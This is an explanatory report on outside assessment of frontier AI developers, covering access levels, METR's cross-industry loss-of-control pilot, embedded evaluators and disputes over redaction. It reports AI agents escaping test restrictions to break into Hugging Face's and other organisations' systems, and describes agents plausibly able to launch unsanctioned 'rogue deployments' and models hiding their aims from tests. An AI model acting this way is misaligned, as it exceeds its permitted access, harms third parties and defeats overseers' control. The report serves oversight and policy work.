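# Joint third-party assessment of frontier AI developers and how governments use it

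## What an outside assessment of an AI developer is, and why governments might share one

A third-party assessment of a frontier AI developer is an examination of the company or its models by a body that the company neither owns nor controls. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most have their headquarters in the United States. The assessors are mainly small nonprofits, such as METR in the United States, and government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. A joint assessment is one that several governments commission, carry out or agree to rely on together.

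Governments elsewhere still have to decide whether ministries may buy these models, whether banks and hospitals may depend on them, and how urgently to prepare for their misuse. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, since it knows what models it runs internally, what went wrong in testing and what it left out of its publications. The Decoder wrote in January 2026 that governments and consumers have to trust what the companies tell them.

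*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ministry that had carefully tested OpenAI's public products beforehand would have learned very little about the internal monitoring and containment that failed.

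### Four kinds of assessment

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The results hold for the model under the test conditions, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure they reveal much beyond those conditions. Bad results are also more informative than good ones, since the model could behave worse than it did in testing.

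An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. METR did something close to this when it reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. An audit reveals little, though, if the claims are too weak. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company thought about safety before releasing a product without learning whether the product is safe.

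Ratings rely on public documents. SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades developers on the safety frameworks they publish. It needs no permission, so it can cover companies that refuse outside assessors. However, a company with a well-written framework may score well even if its safety practices are poor.

Certification ends in a mark or certificate that others can rely on without reading the underlying report. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, examines electrical goods and other products against safety standards, and manufacturers put its UL mark on those that pass. A similar mark for the overall safety of a frontier AI developer would need detailed criteria, which the field had not agreed on at the start of 2026.

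A good audit of an AI company requires more than good evaluations of individual models. Developers run many systems at once, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor may correctly find that the flagship model has strong safeguards while the developer runs a riskier system elsewhere. The flagship can also change after the test if the developer connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.

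### Access

Access means the models, records, staff and systems that an assessor may examine. The most limited form is access to the public product, which anyone can test. The next level is access to an unreleased model, usually through an API, an interface that lets the assessor's software send queries and collect answers. Specialists call this black-box access because the assessor sees only the inputs and outputs. The developer may also supply a version with few or no safeguards, so the assessor can see what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

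With grey-box access, the assessor sees part of the model's working, such as its written intermediate reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Some developers also permit fine-tuning, which is further training on data the assessor chooses. With white-box access, the assessor can also examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity as it runs.

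Access to the company is separate from access to the model, so an assessor could study every weight without seeing an incident report. Other records relevant to safety include training logs, internal risk assessments, accounts of how the company used its computing power and minutes of the meetings that approved a release. Interviews with staff help establish whether anyone followed the written procedure. The deepest arrangement, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embedded evaluators, gives an outsider access close to that of an employee, usually on the company's premises.

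Most outside assessments still involve limited access. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that most consisted of testing model versions through an API. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades access under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model generates its answers, and some detailed information about the system. This level corresponds to the best access that outside evaluators had received by January 2026. No developer appeared to have given them more than the code's minimum of 20 business days.

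Any description of access should therefore include how much time evaluators have and whether the model stays the same during testing. Some developers have updated a model halfway through a test, which invalidated the earlier results, or set query limits too low for evaluators to finish a thorough test.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assessor who spent three weeks with an API and one who spent a year inside the company can both call their work an audit. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. A level indicates how much confidence a sceptical reader can place in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

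| Level | Typical length | What auditors examine | What they could detect | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through an API, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
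| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

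The last column may be the most useful for a foreign government. At AAL-1, the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence and check that the model they tested is the one the company deployed, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 depends much less on that assumption. But Brundage and his co-authors think that a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. That reader would need AAL-4, which they intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

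They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that have built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, but gave early and late 2027 as possible dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 respectively, if large investments began soon. A government that adopts their recommendations today will therefore still have to trust the developer not to lie.

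The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but it describes these estimates as very uncertain.

The scheme comes from people who want more auditing. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that launched alongside the proposal, and its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the main auditor, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*. The proposal describes the levels as preliminary sketches. They are useful here mainly as terms for comparing arrangements that would otherwise all be called independent assessment.

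### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member firms build frontier models. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) gives the view those firms could agree on. The report treats outside assessment as a complement to a developer's internal safety work, not a replacement for it, and does not cover regulatory compliance or wider auditing.

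The report gives outsiders three functions within those bounds. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The assessor might also review the developer's whole argument, from test results to the decision to release. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation is closer to consultancy. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer lacks the expertise to design.

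The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and to give them only the information necessary. Charnock and colleagues would instead give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk work, plus anything else they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse.

The disagreement is about whether anyone can know in advance which information is necessary. The developer probably can when an assessor is rerunning a published test. This seems unlikely when the assessor is searching for an unreported weakness in internal monitoring, because the assessor has to look around before knowing what to request. Developers have reasons for caution, since an outsider on the premises will come across trade secrets by accident, may uncover something that creates legal trouble, and takes up busy employees'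 time. Charnock and colleagues would address these concerns with supervision, limits on what evaluators can carry away, and contracts that bar them from joining a competitor for a period. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the principle of employee-like access in September 2026, so the Forum's report now understates the access that at least two of its members say they will allow.

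The field's weaknesses are largely undisputed. The Forum itself writes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and that assessors lack sustainable funding.

### Mandate and funding

An assessor's mandate is the source and extent of its authority, which may come from a voluntary agreement, a contract or a law. In late September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that the document signalled no government regulation for now, so the mandate is voluntary. Most assessments are done under confidential contracts that specify what the assessor may see and publish. A law can make assessment compulsory, as in Illinois, where large developers must hire an independent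 auditor every year.

Assessors get most of their funding from philanthropy and from the developers they assess. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that this dependence can weaken scrutiny even without outright fraud. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it earned millions in consulting fees from the American energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The EU code tells developers of models that could pose systemic risks to let external evaluators test them for free (Fortune, 2026), but someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

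An assessor can have a strong mandate without being financially independent, as when the law requires an audit but the company chooses and pays the auditor. A charity-funded nonprofit may be financially independent but have a weak mandate, and a developer can end its access by declining the next request.

### What governments could share

Governments could share the funding of an assessment by paying into a common fund. They could share its method by agreeing on the tests, the scoring and the evidence that an assessor must collect, or its findings by passing on results in full or in summary. They could do any one of these without the others, for instance by agreeing on a test that each then runs in secret.

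Governments that share an assessment usually still decide for themselves whether to buy a model, restrict it, demand changes or do nothing. Financial reporting already works this way, as Scholl describes it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. An accounting firm examines a company's books, and lenders, shareholders and business partners each use the report to make their own decisions. Two governments could likewise accept the same finding about a model's hacking ability and act differently, because one runs fragile public networks and the other does not.

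The best argument for sharing an assessment is the shortage of assessors. Brundage and his co-authors estimated at the start of 2026 that there were probably only a few hundred full-time employees dedicated to assessing the safety of frontier AI. UK AISI alone had more than 100 technical staff. If ten governments each wanted a body of that size, they would need over a thousand people, many more than the field had.

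Saving money is a fairly weak reason for governments to share an assessment. If an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, most governments could afford one alone, and even continuous audits of five developers would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A common fund matters more because developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. There is an industrial precedent for such pooling. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and Koivula and Tlaie trace today's TÜV inspection bodies back to it.

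A shared assessment would also spare developers repeated work. Ten separate assessments would each require a contract, a security review and interviews with the same few safety staff. A developer that has to choose among the requests will presumably favour the governments it most needs to please and leave smaller countries until last.

A shared method would also remove one source of disagreement between governments. Assessors differ in the threats they consider, the scores they assign and the point at which they call an ability dangerous, so two ministries may disagree about a model only because their rubrics differ. METR has tried a single procedure on four developers, and the International Network, a group of ten government bodies, has run joint tests of models.

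The need for secrecy weighs against sharing assessments. A detailed assessment may describe an unfixed security flaw or a way to make a biological weapon, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some of the material. Governments could share summaries instead, but readers would then have to trust the government that wrote the summary, much as they previously had to trust the company.

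National interests also differ. Evidence that a model is very good at breaking into computer networks is a warning to a country that expects to be a target, but may be useful to one whose intelligence services want to use the model. The host state, the country with direct legal authority over the developer, may want its companies to succeed abroad. Governments may therefore withhold the findings their partners most need.

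A shared assessment can also spread one mistake to everybody who relies on it. Scholl points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. Investors then relied on top ratings that did not match the risks. Scholl uses the example to criticize a market of private verifiers whom AI developers would choose and pay. Governments that appointed and paid a joint assessor would avoid that conflict of interest. But if the assessor missed a dangerous ability, every member government would miss it too, and their agreement might look like confirmation.

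One remedy is to pay for a second team that uses different methods, since agreement between separate assessors is stronger evidence than one result repeated. But this takes up more of the scarce experts' time, which sharing was supposed to save. Another is to share the underlying evidence along with the conclusion, so that a member with its own specialists can check the reasoning, but sharing the evidence makes the secrecy problem worse.

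Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A method that ten governments must approve will probably change even more slowly.

None of these benefits gives a government leverage, which is the ability to change what a developer or another government does because refusing would leave that party worse off. This matters most to middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that host none of the leading developers. A middle power may have an excellent report on an American company and no way to make the company act on it. It could withhold public contracts or restrict sales, and a developer would find the loss of ten governments' business harder to ignore than the loss of one. But that requires all ten to respond to the report in the same way, and each government usually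 decides its response for itself.

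## METR's assessment of four developers by one procedure

METR has tested models in partnership with their developers since March 2023, when it published results on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. For most of that time it examined models individually, usually around their release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct the AI systems they run.

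METR published the first such assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on 19 May 2026. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked at all four companies over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, and asked them for the same kinds of evidence. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, calls the report the first independent assessment of loss-of-control risks across the industry.

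METR assessed whole companies rather than single models. The nonprofit argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodic company assessments are much more promising for this kind of risk than checks on a single model at release.

### How the pilot worked

Participation was voluntary, and METR negotiated an agreement with each company. A company could leave without public notice as long as it had not yet approved the use of any of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, but it could not veto the public report. METR describes the lack of a veto as a meaningful improvement, since earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for the developer's approval.

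Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information on the same three subjects: what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

METR had already put written questions to a developer in 2025, when OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about its model GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Asking four companies about the same subjects also lets an assessor notice when one company's answer is much less detailed than the others'.

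METR combined this information with its own tests, which used six benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. METR relied solely on the companies' statements for some facts, such as that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The pilot therefore had some features of AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2), such as access to reasoning and incident records, but lacked the independent checks that the level requires throughout.

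METR also had deeper evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies, because a METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately from the pilot, but METR used the findings. METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI and published it in October, too late for the May report.

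After the analysis, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long. One week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval. During that week, it made minor edits to correct details or add information that the companies offered.

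METR opens the public report by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information from any company was important to its conclusions. However, companies did remove material, including what METR calls interesting pieces of colour that supported its main claims. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgment.

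METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

### The August to October exercise

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. The next exercise on its list, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, covered only Anthropic and aimed to find out how much the use of AI was speeding up the company's research and development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company and METR had begun this work earlier in the year and that it was separate from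 the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September.

| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment and keep it running? | How much faster is the company improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI? |
| Company's power over the public text | Could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Could redact any non-public information |
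| Effect of redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where noted | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Time from end of assessment to publication | About nine weeks | One week |

METR had much deeper access to data than in the pilot. Its summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of improvements in training efficiency, internal surveys, and figures on computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics that both sides had agreed in advance and that excluded particularly sensitive matters. In a few cases, Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share.

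METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

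Readers outside METR and Anthropic can check little of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worried METR.

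METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is better than the pilot's single statement because it shows readers where the gaps are, but the gaps are far larger than in the pilot. The likely reason is that evidence about why a company is getting faster is very useful to its rivals, probably more useful than evidence about how it monitors its agents. If so, governments should expect the least public evidence on the pace of progress, even when an assessor has seen a lot.

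The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Governments had no opportunity to assess the same data, though one with its own specialists might well have weighed it differently.

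### Reviews of developers' own risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that argue for a conclusion about the risk from its models. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, Anthropic chooses the question and makes the argument, and METR checks whether the evidence supports it. This takes less work than an assessment from scratch, but METR is mostly limited to the topics Anthropic chose.

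For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, METR received non-public material, including a draft of an internal review of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this argument relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see, such as internal tests of the models' research ability. METR tried to mark each place where its opinion depended on such evidence.

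In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the original and added an appendix on the differences between the two. Governments could copy this simple practice. If an assessor publishes only its opinion of the revised text, readers cannot tell what it thought of the developer's first version.

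METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. It saw both the public and private versions, and had data from its 11 weeks at the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

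A rating based on public documents could hardly have found this, because the understatement was in the public document. But the finding does not bind Anthropic, because the threshold is part of the company's own safety policy and Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed it. McCandlish responded that in the following weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy.

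### An inquiry after the Hugging Face incident

METR has also investigated an event after it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and on 28 July METR published a note on how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, including what questions they should answer, what access they might need and how to share the findings. METR's approach includes reading transcripts of what the agents did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

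METR published its findings on 26 August and, in the title, called the work a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Redwood Research documented the incident alongside METR. METR lists the inquiry as a partnership, its label for work that involves a company. It accepts no compensation for such assessments, though OpenAI and other developers have given it free access and tokens (the units in which companies measure model use). Cooperation was hard to avoid because OpenAI held the records needed to investigate how the agents reasoned.

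This kind of inquiry involves an easier question than the pilot did. In the spring, METR had to judge whether agents could plausibly do certain things, whereas in August it was explaining something they had done. The evidence is also less likely to go out of date, because a later model does not change what happened in July. A company probably also finds it harder to refuse an inquiry. It could have left the pilot unnoticed, but a break-in at another company's systems is public, and people will ask who is investigating it.

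The drawback is that the harm has already occurred. The study also examined only how the agents behaved, not why OpenAI's managers thought the test environment was secure. A government that needs to know whether the company has since become safer would have to ask for a different study.

American legislators got some use from the work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future cases. By early October METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into outside organisations' systems from test environments.

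### What a government could learn from the pilot

METR's lawyers describe the Frontier Risk Report as an evidence base for governments, among others. It is most useful to a government that wants to know whether the industry's internal use of AI deserves attention, and much less useful to a ministry choosing between two suppliers.

METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The public report names the participants, and an appendix contains information that Anthropic shared, but a company could ask METR to anonymise its non-public information elsewhere. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It says it made these choices because it needs strong working relationships with the companies. This is reasonable for a first attempt, since a company that expected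 to rank last would have had the most reason not to take part. But it leaves the information needed to compare the companies in the four private reports. A government could ask each developer for its copy before signing a contract, and take any refusal into account.

This dependence on good relations is the most serious weakness of the pilot, and it affected redactions as well as the comparisons. METR says it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. It now has more to lose from a quarrel, because Anthropic has begun to give a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded mostly by donations, but it cannot do this work if the companies stop inviting it.

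METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, and there is evidence that it will publish unwelcome ones. It contradicted Anthropic's account of its own acceleration in the same month that the company planned to go public. But Anthropic had invited scrutiny and agreed to let METR state its main conclusions freely, so this example is weaker evidence of how METR would treat a developer that was looking for a reason to leave.

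Because companies could withdraw without being named, a reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process, disliked what METR was finding and left. If that happened, the remaining companies would on average look safer than the ones that started, and the conclusion about the industry would be too favourable. METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn for any reason and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It says it offered the exit and avoided comparisons because its work relies on good relationships with the companies. A government paying for a second round could still let companies withdraw but require the assessor to publish the names of any that did.

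Redacted evidence is a different problem, because a government may be able to obtain it by law. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. thezvi, who fears that AI systems will soon develop their own successors without human help, endorses the suggestion and wants Congress to ask for METR's full report. A parliament in a middle power could hold a hearing on the same subject, but it would find it much harder to compel an American company to produce the report.

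The findings also go out of date quickly. The pilot's assessment window closed on 16 March, so its conclusions were nine weeks old at publication. If a developer now improves its models at twice the earlier rate, a nine-week delay misses as much progress as an eighteen-week delay used to. METR's review of Anthropic's August report appeared almost four months after the date of the models it discussed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three more unreleased models in that time, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October.

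METR wants to repeat the assessment regularly and agree on the rules beforehand. It concluded from the pilot that future assessments need clearer standards for what a company should disclose to the assessor and to the public. In October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. METR has also divided the assessment of loss-of-control risk into three parts: a developer's incidents and training, its ability to catch agents that cause harm, and the effect of AI on its pace of research.

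A second round with all four companies would test whether they accept those terms. METR lists only two exercises so far, the pilot and the study of Anthropic, so its latest findings of this kind about Google and Meta date from March 2026.

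## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's spring pilot and its autumn study of Anthropic each had an agreed question and an end date. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, however, could in principle follow up a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. The agreements the companies reached over the next two months differ a good deal from each other and, in OpenAI's case, from what it had promised.

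### The pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

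On 29 September, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that six technology companies signed. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters noted that it left open how to conduct the reviews. Each signatory can therefore choose who evaluates it, what they evaluate and the rules for publishing the evaluation. This commitment is much weaker than Altman's, which at least named a level of access.

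### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1, published an open letter on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on what they find.
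2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
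5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable risk work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which later appeared in the two companies' plans, signed in a personal capacity. The letter is therefore partly a negotiating position, though most of its conditions would be familiar to a financial auditor.

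Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has its own, narrower rules. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It also declines work that would lead to its results being misrepresented, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine training runs, not just finished models. They would look at intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo proposes this because a model that can hide its aims might pass every test of its final version, while earlier versions and training records could show how the behaviour developed.

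OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a rule, which no outsider could exploit. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing. That makes a test easier to plan, but it could stop an evaluator from pursuing something unexpected.

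### The dispute over editorial control

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work, and another would have barred evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

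Having a colleague watch when an employee talks to an evaluator might prevent leaks, and so might banning evaluators from working at two companies. But the employee would be less likely to speak frankly, and the ban would exclude the people best able to compare the companies.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

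These replies leave much of the dispute unresolved. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over whole reports, but a developer that decides what counts as confidential may not need one. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research shows how much a company can remove without changing the conclusions.

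### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. All three researchers warned in a letter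 that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to talk.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but gives no details. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

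An outsider cannot tell from these statements which account is right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them could have seen the evidence. The effect on evaluators depends less on who is right than on what employees believe. If employees think that talking to METR could get them fired, they will say less, and even an evaluator with perfect access to the computer systems would lose one of its best sources.

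### Anthropic's agreements

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

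METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. In return, the six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

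These terms belong to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs approval to publish, though Anthropic said it would consider wider rights afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

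The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Anthropic pays for the work, although Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

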